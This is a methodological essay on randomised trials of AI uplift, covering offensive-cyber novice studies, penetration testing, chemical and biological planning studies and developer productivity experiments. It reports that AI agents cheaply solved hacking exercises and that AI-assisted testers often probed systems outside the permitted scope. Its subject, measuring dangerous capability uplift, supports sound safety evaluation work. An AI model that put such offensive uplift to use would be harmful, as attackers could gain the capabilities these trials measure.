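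In a hypothetical group of 100 novices, 20 would finish unaided, in four hours on average. With AI, those 20 finish in an average of two hours, and 18 others, who would have failed alone, finish in an average of six. The average time among finishers is then 3.9 hours, so AI appears to save almost no time even though it halved the average time of those who could already do the task. If AI instead led some slow finishers to give up, the comparison could overstate the time saved. Reweighting 2.2 and 1.4 by a population's skill mix would therefore not give that population's average speed-up.

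### Refusals are part of the treatment

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those, a fifth of the AI arm, needed three or more follow-ups. The 18 and 5 points are therefore effects of access to models that sometimes refuse, averaged over participants who did and did not encounter refusals.

Excluding participants who met refusals would not show what the models could do if they never refused, because refusals, like missed sessions in the biology trial, happen after randomisation. A participant who gets far into an attack will probably ask a question that the model refuses, while someone who gives up in the first hour may never ask one.

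Refusals could have a large effect on uplift. If half the participants in each tier met refusals, and refusals halved their uplift, the uplift without refusals would be 24 points for novices and 6.7 for technical participants. The population with 80% novices would then average 20.5 points instead of 15.4. The trial can't be used to check this estimate because the researchers did not randomise refusals. A third arm, using the same models with their safeguards turned off, would measure the difference directly.

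Trials also differ in their models' safeguards. The biology trial gave participants models without safety classifiers. A study of security testers, discussed below, used a model selected partly because safety refusals rarely interrupted authorised work. A difference in uplift between these trials and RAND's may partly reflect the safeguards, regardless of participants' skill.

### The same population with a newer tool

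In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model run commands and work through a long task. They wrote simple prompts containing no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 as the model, Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the trial had been given eight hours.

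The follow-up had no control arm and recruited no novices, so it did not measure uplift. One model also used progress that another had left on the target system, which saved time and money. But the follow-up makes the earlier averages a poor guide to what the same people could do now. The table below shows what might happen on a hard exercise that nobody completes unaided, assuming that anyone who can install the agent succeeds. In the last column, 70% of novices and 95% of technical people can install it.

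| Population | Uplift with 2025 chatbots | With an agent everyone can install | With an agent some cannot install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% novices | about 0 | 100 points | 75 points |
| 20% novices | about 0 | 100 points | 90 points |

The average has gone from almost nothing to most of the possible range, although neither population has changed. In the last column, the more technical population gains more than the other, reversing the order on the easiest chain. Installation is a plausible obstacle, since Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical users may still find it daunting, though chatbots can help with it.

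UK AISI's measurements suggest how quickly such averages go out of date. The institute tracks a "time horizon", the length of cybersecurity task, measured by how long human experts would take, that leading models can complete on their own with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months. At the faster rate, it would have grown about fourfold between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial came out, and May 2026, when the trial was published. The time horizon measures what models can do alone, so it does not translate directly into uplift.

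The exercises can also become too easy. UK AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. Once everyone with AI completes an exercise, the uplift is 100% minus the unaided success rate, and a better model cannot increase it. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which defenders detect and respond to the attack. They also point out that AI may help defenders, which an uplift study of attackers does not measure.

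### Pairing people before the draw

In a November 2026 trial described in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with more experience for penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Each person had eight hours and an identical copy of a simulated network. The AI arm used Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The researchers used participants' résumés and project records to sort them into four levels of experience. They then formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience, taking familiarity with language models into account where they could, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI.

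| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gained a foothold in the outer network | 100% | 100% |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 15% | 65% |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 10% | 75% |

The uplift for finding an internal weakness is 50 percentage points, with an interval from about 24 to 76 if the arms are treated as two separate groups of 20. The outer network shows a ceiling effect, because everyone got in without AI and AI could not raise the rate. The last row shows a harm, which an average that counted only successful attacks would miss.

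In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had the higher score. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 2,500 trials. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

Like stratified assignment, pairing prevents unlucky draws. Six of the 40 participants had the highest level of experience, and pairing put three in each arm. If the researchers had drawn the arms at random from the whole group, there would have been an 18% chance that at least five of the six ended up in the same arm.

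It also makes the estimate more precise. With $J$ pairs, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each arm and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of paired people, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{J}(1-\rho).$$

When partners have the same skill and skill correlates with the outcome at $r$, $\rho$ is about $r^2$. Pairing therefore removes about as much of the variance as adjusting for skill in a regression afterwards, without researchers having to guess the shape of the relationship between skill and success. The gain depends on how well experience predicts performance. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* reports that holders of a professional hacking certificate scored significantly higher on a skills test, so using certificates to form pairs may be cheaper than testing everyone.

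Yu and colleagues also ran the AI agent once without a person. It scored 76, above the average for people with AI, but found no weaknesses in the internal network. They take this as a sign that getting deeper into a network still requires human involvement. One run is weak evidence for that, because an agent that found an internal weakness in 65% of runs, the same rate as people with AI, would still find none in the other 35%.

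Pairing makes the two arms similar, but it does not make the 40 participants representative of other populations. Of the 20 pairs, three had the highest level of experience, ten the next, six the third and one the lowest. All the results in the table are averages over that mix. If the shares in a target population were 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, from the highest level to the lowest, the single least experienced pair would determine half of the population's estimated average. The 20 pairs would together provide about as much information as four pairs drawn evenly from that population. The trial included no pairs of complete novices.

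## Three studies that define a novice differently

Safety policies set thresholds for novices, but each uplift study uses its own definition of a novice. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems and tests them, accepted someone with a film degree as a novice in biology. Amazon's study of biological planning would have excluded that person for knowing too little if they had never taken a college biology course. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States would have accepted them if they worked there. A second-year biology student with some laboratory experience could have joined Amazon's study but not the Los Alamos pilot.

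### Ten people and about 200 questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with computer-based biology problems. It defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' self-reported backgrounds.

The participants formed two groups. Ten people from outside science and engineering answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, for $28 an hour. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on long coding tasks for $50 an hour, usually one task each. Scale Labs' own summary describes the ten as coming from the humanities, but the paper's list of their studies also includes computer science, kinesiology and psychology. One participant's notes mention "my past wet lab work",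 which would have ruled that person out at Los Alamos. Some people in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so not all of them were novices with AI.

The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without language models. The other ten participants alternated, doing one task with the models and the next without. Because each of the ten worked both ways, differences in their general ability largely cancel out, even without a skill test. But because the conditions alternated instead of being randomised, a participant could predict which came next. Anything learned from a model on one task could also help with the next, which would make the uplift look smaller.

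In its headline result, the paper reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5 and an uplift of 12 or 13 percentage points. Multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, whereas multiplying the accuracy itself gives 21%. If accuracy without a model was exactly 5%, the interval for the uplift runs from about 7 to 22 points.

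Zhang and colleagues say only that the two accuracies come "after adjusting for variability". They do specify a regression for features of participants' written answers, such as length and clarity:

$$y_{ibj}=\mu_{ba}+u_i+s_iA+v_j+\varepsilon_{ibj}.$$

Here $\mu_{ba}$ is the average for benchmark $b$ in condition $a$, $u_i$ is person $i$'s general tendency, $s_i$ is how far that person's response to the models departs from the average, $v_j$ is the effect of question $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ibj}$ is the remaining error. $A$ is 1 with the models and 0 without. The regression has no covariate for education, biology knowledge or experience with AI. If the accuracy figures come from a similar regression, they adjust for participant and question, but they do not show how uplift changes with measured skill.

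The 5% and 17% may also describe a typical person on a typical question rather than an average over all people and questions. Suppose the success rate on a typical question is 5% without the models, and question difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. With an odds ratio of 4.16, the average success rate over all questions would be about 13% without the models and 28% with them. The uplift would be about 15 points, but the ratio of the two success rates would fall to 2.1.

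The results for individual benchmarks vary far more than the headline suggests:

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points |

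Participants in both arms of Long-Form Virology received the key scientific paper, which probably reduced how much the models could help. On another coding task, nobody scored any points, with or without the models.

The last two rows describe the programmers. The first two describe the ten other participants, who supplied the results for six of the eight benchmarks. Those six benchmarks contained about 200 questions, but the number of participants limits how well their average generalises to other people. If true uplift varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of ten would estimate the average for similar people with a standard error of 3.2 points, however many questions each participant answered.

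### Experts who never used the models

Experts had attempted four of the benchmarks, and novices with language models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts were a separate group who worked without language models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The novices' lead of 5.5 points is their uplift from the models (22.6 points) minus the experts' lead over novices without models (17.1 points), so it doesn't measure how much the models would help an expert.

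Standardising the result to experts would require a prediction of how experts do with the models, but neither arm included any. Even if 22.2% is the right unaided score, their uplift could be anything from −22.2 to 77.8 points. Borrowing the novices' result does not help much, because the choice of measure again matters:

| Novice result assumed to hold for experts | Experts' score with models | Uplift |
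|---|---|---|
| Difference of 22.6 points | 44.8% | 22.6 points |
| Odds ratio of 7.1 | 67% | 45 points |
| Ratio of 5.4 | 121% | impossible |

A randomised estimate of expert uplift would need experts in both arms, with the same time limit.

### A floor and a ceiling

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, drew a much sharper boundary. Their study, by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, asked people to write hypothetical attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. The researchers wanted people with a little technical training, and set a minimum and a maximum for each domain:

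| Domain | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience |
| Radiological | One completed course covering radiation | An unfinished major in physics or a related field that included relevant coursework |
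| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Gupta and colleagues exclude people below the floor, reasoning that such people could not act on a model's guidance and would face obstacles at every later stage. They set no floor in the nuclear domain because an introductory course there would give people little relevant knowledge. Their reason for excluding people may be right, but it assumes that the uplift of unskilled people hardly matters, and only the nuclear part of the study could test that assumption.

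The paper excludes skilled people partly because safety policies are about whether AI enables people who were not already capable, which is a good reason to leave experts out of the average. Its other reason is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but a proper control arm prevents this. If experts succeed 80% of the time without AI and 82% with it, their uplift is 2 points. Mixing them equally with novices who gain 20 points would lower the average uplift from 20 to 11.

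The researchers divided participants in each domain into three groups. The control group wrote plans using the internet, and the AI-only group used a pre-release model from the start. The crossover group wrote plans without the model on the first day and later revised them with it. This design gives two measures of uplift. "Generative" uplift compares the AI-only group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups, and "revisionist" uplift compares the crossover group's revised plans with its first drafts.

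The revisionist comparison uses the same people, which removes differences in skill, but they also had four more hours. No group revised its plans without the model, so the improvement combines the model's effect with that of a second day's work.

Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. A domain showed "material uplift" only if at least one score improved significantly, and by at least 10% of its range, in both comparisons.

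| Domain | Crossover, control, AI-only | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Rated chance of delivery | Threshold for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The ratings in the fourth and fifth columns cover only work done with the model, so they do not measure uplift. The thresholds for delivery are based on how often past plots or thefts got that far. The 11% rating in the chemical domain is far below the chemical threshold but would have exceeded the radiological one. Amazon changed the model after these results, and the results of follow-up tests no longer exceeded the thresholds.

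The participants also differed across the four domains. Courses covering radiation are less common than chemistry courses, and the students who take them may be further into a science degree. The radiological result may therefore partly reflect who took part, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the subject matter.

### From 7,000 invitations to 527 participants

In their tutorial on extending trial results, Dahabreh and colleagues distinguish the people eligible for a trial, the people invited and the people who take part. Each step can change the mix of effect modifiers. Amazon's study shows how few people may remain:

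| Stage | People | What decides who gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone between the floor and the ceiling | Unknown | Education and experience |
| Invited | Over 7,000 | Contact with the researchers' institutions, student and faculty mailing lists, or social media |
| Registered | Over 2,000 | Willingness to take part |
| Usable | 527 | Eligibility, availability and completing the work |

At most 7.5% of the people invited ended up in the study, as did about a quarter of those who registered. (The groups in the previous table add up to 531, a small discrepancy that the paper does not explain.) Some of this loss is harmless, because researchers sent invitations before checking eligibility and many of the people lost may never have belonged to the population of interest. But losing eligible people, who ignored the invitation or dropped out later, can make the average unrepresentative.

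Suppose that 4,000 of the 7,000 were eligible: 3,000 who had taken a single course and 1,000 who were partway through a degree. Degree students are more interested, so 20% of them complete the study, compared with 10% of the others. The sample then has 300 single-course participants and 200 degree students. If AI adds 20 points for the first group and 8 for the second, the average is

(0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 8) = 15.2 points

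in the sample, but

(0.75 × 20) + (0.25 × 8) = 17 points

among everyone invited who was eligible.

On its registration form, Amazon asked all 2,000 or so registrants about their coursework, degree status and experience with language models. Researchers could therefore partly correct the problem by reweighting the participants to match all eligible registrants. This would treat the study as what Dahabreh and colleagues call a trial nested in a larger cohort. Reweighting could not account for the 5,000 or so people who never filled in the form.

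Dropping out after assignment would be more serious, because access to the model could affect who finishes. The published figures do not show how many people did so. The researchers also checked each plan for completeness before sending it to the experts, so whether a plan counted as "usable" may depend partly on how the work went.

*Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) notes that being invited to a trial or taking part in it may also affect the outcome, separately from the treatment. Amazon gave participants a sample plan and a facilitator who checked on them during the day, neither of which an eligible person working alone would have.

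### Ten employees at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1. Participants had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, and could try again if they failed.

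| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points |

One more success in the control arm would have halved the uplift in the first row. An approximate 95% interval for that 40-point uplift is −16 to 73 points, which includes both moderate harm and a very large benefit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, recommends that researchers state clearly what effects an uplift study has the power to detect. With five people in each arm, a two-sided exact test reaches the 5% level only if the arms differ by at least four successes, or 80 points. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would find a significant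 effect about 14% of the time.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter P value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. The Los Alamos pilot was too small to meet it. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the P value would have been 0.008.

Adjusting for skill would not make such a small trial reliable. In the simulations described earlier, standardisation was unreliable with 30 people, and in a regression on ten people, one unusual participant could determine the slope.

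Ten people can still show whether a study is workable and where participants get stuck. Nine of the ten passed the first day, but only four of those nine passed the second, and all four passed the third. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice also referred to a nonexistent red button on laboratory equipment. One clear case shows that such an error happens, but not how often.

The pilot's comparison also had a problem, because experts helped participants who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt, and gave them guidance before a second attempt. The control arm therefore had occasional expert help as well as the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy without AI to reveal much uplift, but warned that this help makes the success rates an unreliable guide to the task's difficulty.

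For larger studies, they suggest a rule of thumb based on persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI arm should have about 100 people, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. A group of that size would have a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Showing that AI caused it would still require a control arm.

### The same adjustment, different people

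| | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | People who report little or no experience of complex biological experiments | People between a floor and a ceiling set for each domain | People with no laboratory experience |
| Who took part | 10 people from mostly non-technical backgrounds and 47 programmers | 527 people reached through universities, personal contacts and social media | 10 employees of a national laboratory |
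| Assignment | Alternating for the 10, random for the 47 | Three groups, with similar experience of language models | Random |
| Work | Questions and coding | Written plans | Laboratory work |
| Background information | Self-reported education and experience | Coursework, degree status and experience with language models | No laboratory experience |

The trial of novices in a wet laboratory accepted participants with up to two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

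Suppose that all of these studies had used the same task, the same model and the same skill test. Suppose also that uplift at each skill level was the same as in the invented trial: 20, 15 and 5 points. If the researchers standardised over their own participants, these invented skill mixes would give three different answers:

| Study | Low, middle, high skill | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 80%, 15%, 5% | 18.5 points |
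| Amazon | 20%, 60%, 20% | 14 points |
| Los Alamos | 60%, 20%, 20% | 16 points |

All three averages are correct for the people they cover. To make them comparable, researchers would have to average each study's predictions over the same population. If that population had equal shares of the three skill levels, each study's average would be 13.3 points.

The real studies do not allow this. They share no skill test, and "one microbiology course" has no equivalent in the Los Alamos data. They also measured different outcomes and used different models. Pooling their results would not produce the average for novices in general either. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) notes that a conventional pooled estimate does not usually describe the effect in any particular target population. Such an estimate weights studies mainly by their precision, so the largest study would count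 most, whoever its participants were.

### Does an eligibility rule define a target population?

*Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) argues that the research question should determine the target population. Amazon came closest to doing this, because it based its lower and upper limits on the kind of person safety policies describe. The Los Alamos rule mainly selected suitable volunteers from the laboratory's own staff. Scale AI's definition was broad enough to include both a film graduate and a programmer, and the researchers gave them different tasks.

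Even a carefully chosen rule for who is in the population isn't enough to calculate an average. The average also depends on how many people of each kind there are, which in a trial is determined by recruitment.

A rule for who counts as a novice defines a target population if it names a place and a time and someone can count the people who meet it. One example is "adults in the United States in 2026 who have completed one college microbiology course but no biology degree". Education records or a survey could supply the weights.

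Some entry requirements, such as a trial's location, need not limit the target population. Employment at Los Alamos might be one of these. Amazon's skill ceiling does limit the target population, because it excludes people for having more of the skill that is likely to change the effect.

Without such a count, the defensible claim is much narrower than the word "novice" suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating results, which includes the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period. For Amazon's radiological result, the population would be people the researchers could reach who had taken a course covering radiation, had not finished a relevant degree, and were willing to spend at least six hours writing a plan.

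## Software developers and who agrees to be randomised

Programmers who join a trial of AI assistance agree to do some work without AI, and by 2026 many no longer wanted to do that. This reluctance affected the second of METR's two trials with experienced developers much more than the first.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants had an average of five years' experience with the large open-source projects they worked on. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in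 assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

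METR did not test the developers' skill. The regression adjusts instead for $F_{ij}$, developer $i$'s own forecast of how long task $j$ would take without AI:

$$\log T_{ij}=\alpha+\beta A_{ij}+\delta\log F_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$T_{ij}$ is the time the task took, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the developer could use AI, and the percentage change in time is $e^{\beta}-1$. A forecast reflects both the difficulty of the task and the speed of the developer, which may be why a separate term for each developer added little. Adjusting for the forecast mattered more. The raw average times differed by 34%, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others.

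### What comparing people with themselves achieves

Each developer does some tasks with AI and others without it, so stable differences in speed between developers cancel out, much as they did for the ten people who alternated in Scale AI's study. In a trial that randomises people, those differences add noise.

Suppose that $N$ developers do $m$ tasks each. Let $b$ be the standard deviation of the stable differences between developers, and $w$ the standard deviation of what varies from task to task, both in logarithms of time. If AI has the same effect on everyone, the variance of the estimate is

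$$\frac{4}{N}\left(b^2+\frac{w^2}{m}\right)\ \text{when randomising people},\qquad \frac{4w^2}{Nm}\ \text{when randomising tasks}.$$

A trial might have 16 developers with 16 tasks each and $w=0.6$, which is close to what METR's interval implies. If $b$ is 0.5, about one developer in six takes at least 65% longer than a typical one on the same task. Randomising people would then give a standard error of 0.26, and randomising tasks would give 0.075. If AI made no difference, the 95% interval would typically run from about −40% to 67% with people randomised, and from −14% to 16% with tasks randomised. A trial that randomised people would need about 190 developers to be as precise as the one that randomised tasks.

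A regression on a perfect measure of each developer's speed would also remove $b^2$, but the within-person design has the advantage of not needing such a measure.

The cancellation covers only differences that stay the same throughout the trial. METR's developers chose the order of their tasks, so they could have saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, though none reported doing so. They could also have improved with practice, but leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks changed the result little.

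### The average is still over whoever took part

Experts in biology differ so much that it is hard to form two comparable groups of them. Within-person trials might seem to solve this problem, because each expert would do one task with AI and a similar one without it, and so act as their own control.

This is true of the noise but not of the average. Even if a trial measured every expert's uplift without error, its average would still depend on how many early-career researchers and professors had signed up.

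METR's average also depends on how many tasks each developer supplied. One completed 28 tasks and another two, and six of the 16 completed more than half of the tasks. The 19% is therefore closer to an average over tasks than over developers, and a firm would have to reweight it to estimate the effect on its typical employee.

A within-person trial allows an estimate for each person, but these estimates are rough. AI appeared to slow 75% of METR's developers, but this figure does not show whether the effect varied between them. With about 15 tasks each, roughly 70% would appear slower even if AI slowed everyone by exactly 19%, and the rest would look faster by chance.

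If the effect varies between developers, generalising to other developers adds uncertainty. A standard deviation of 0.3 between developers on the log scale would double the variance in the example above. Becker and colleagues found somewhat wider intervals when they resampled developers as well as tasks. Even this method treats the 16 developers as a random draw from a larger population, although METR found them through professional networks, online communities and messages to active contributors.

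### Refusing to work without AI

For the first trial, 51 developers filled in an interest form, METR chose about 20, and a few soon dropped out. Becker and colleagues warned that people who relied heavily on AI might decline to join. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

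A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks with AI allowed took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

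Neither result rules out zero, and the two groups do not clearly differ. The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, with a rough interval from 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the 19% figure covers all 16 original developers, including six who did not return and may have been unusual.

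METR considers the follow-up an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because of who joined and what they worked on. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased the refusals.

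Some problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

### How refusal biases the average

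Suppose METR invites 100 developers who are equally skilled and need 100 minutes for any task without AI. Half are heavy users of AI, which saves them 70 minutes on half of their tasks and 10 on the rest, or 40 on average. The others are light users, and AI saves them 5 minutes on every task. Ten heavy users and 40 light users agree to take part, and the heavy users submit only the tasks on which AI saves them 10 minutes.

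| People and tasks in the average | Heavy users | Light users | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited, all tasks | 50 people, 40 minutes | 50 people, 5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Those who join, all tasks | 10 people, 40 minutes | 40 people, 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Those who join, tasks they submit | 10 people, 10 minutes | 40 people, 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The trial would report an average saving of 6 minutes, but the true average for everyone invited is 22.5 minutes. Adjusting for skill would not change the estimate because all the developers have the same skill, and comparing each developer's times with and without AI would also give 6 minutes. Heavy AI use is a hidden effect modifier that also determines who refuses to be randomised.

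If the researchers had asked about AI use, they could give each group half the weight. This would raise the estimate only to 7.5 minutes, because the heavy users' best tasks are still missing. To correct for the missing tasks, they would need a list of everything the developers worked on, including what they held back, and some evidence of how much AI helps with the tasks held back.

The size of the bias depends on whether developers can tell where AI will help. If their forecasts were no better than guesses, refusals based on them would cause little bias. In the first trial, the forecasts were badly wrong on average but still ranked tasks usefully. AI did not slow developers on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank.

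In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) finds a similar pattern in the follow-up. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The contrast is only suggestive, since TFD gives no uncertainty intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference.

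TFD also makes a rough allowance for refusals. The cut in task time is 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing and that the missing developers resemble that one, which gives a deliberately generous average of about 20%. To reach that average, the missing half would need a cut of 34%, more than any participant's estimated gain, though the people who refused may well have gained more than anyone who took part. METR thinks its own estimates are probably too low, but that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the error.

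METR has considered several remedies. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from choosing what to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also reduce task selection, but more developers would probably refuse, and the estimate would again include differences between people. METR's pilot comparing two models on one task avoided such refusals because nobody had to give up AI.

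### Trials inside companies

Companies can avoid much of this problem by deciding who gets a tool first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyse experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies randomly gave some developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next lines of code. At Microsoft, the control group received no messages about the study, so its members could not decline to take part.

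The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, such as a new feature. Copilot raised this number by 26% among developers who adopted it because of the offer, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

| | METR's first trial | METR's follow-up | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 | September 2022 to December 2023 |
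| Participants | 16 open-source developers | 57 open-source developers | 4,867 company developers |
| AI | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, including agents | GitHub Copilot |
| Unit randomised | Tasks | Tasks | People or teams |
| Outcome | Time per task | Time per task | Pull requests per week |
| Result with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter (returning), 4% shorter (new) | 26% more, among adopters |

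Developers in these experiments could still refuse to use AI, and 30% to 40% never tried Copilot despite reminders and, at Accenture, training. The effect of offering it was therefore much smaller than 26%. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by only 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Adoption differed between the arms by an average of about 18 percentage points over those weeks. If the offer affected only developers who adopted Copilot, the effect on them was 3.9 divided by 0.18, or about 22%. The 26% comes from a similar calculation across the three companies that gives more weight to the weeks when adoption differed most.

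The 26% estimate therefore excludes developers who declined to use Copilot, and METR's follow-up is missing some who were unwilling to work without AI. Both averages cover the people whose behaviour the researchers could change, and no skill test would show how the others differ.

The estimates were also noisy. The increase was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, with standard errors of 13, 19 and 43 percentage points. The estimate from an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants, was a 39% decrease with a standard error of 37 points. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. METR met stronger resistance of this kind three years later.

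### How much of the disagreement skill could explain

The two sets of results look less contradictory after accounting for experience. At Microsoft, where the median tenure was between two and four years, developers with below-median tenure increased their pull requests by 39%, and those with longer tenure by 13%. METR's participants averaged five years on a single project, so the longer-tenured group is the better match.

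Taking 19% longer over each task means completing about 16% fewer tasks per hour, so METR's result is 43 points below Microsoft's average gain of 27%. Using only Microsoft's long-serving developers closes 14 of those points, a third of the gap. That share is very uncertain, because the difference between the two Microsoft groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). It also depends on the method. When Cui and colleagues gave every week equal weight, long-serving developers who adopted Copilot submitted 18% fewer pull requests, which would close the gap completely.

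A split by job level gives a similar contrast, 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. Job level is a weaker baseline measure than length of service because Cui and colleagues had it only from March 2023, six months after the trial began. By then 61% of the AI arm were junior, compared with 55% of the control arm. Copilot is unlikely to have affected promotions so quickly, but it cannot have affected length of service at the start of the trial.

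General experience may matter less than familiarity with the work. METR's developers rated how well they knew each kind of task, and AI slowed them more on the familiar ones. Several reported that AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their codebases, which averaged more than a million lines. Familiarity varies between tasks even for the same developer, so to apply METR's result to another company, researchers would need to know what its developers work on as well as how skilled they are.

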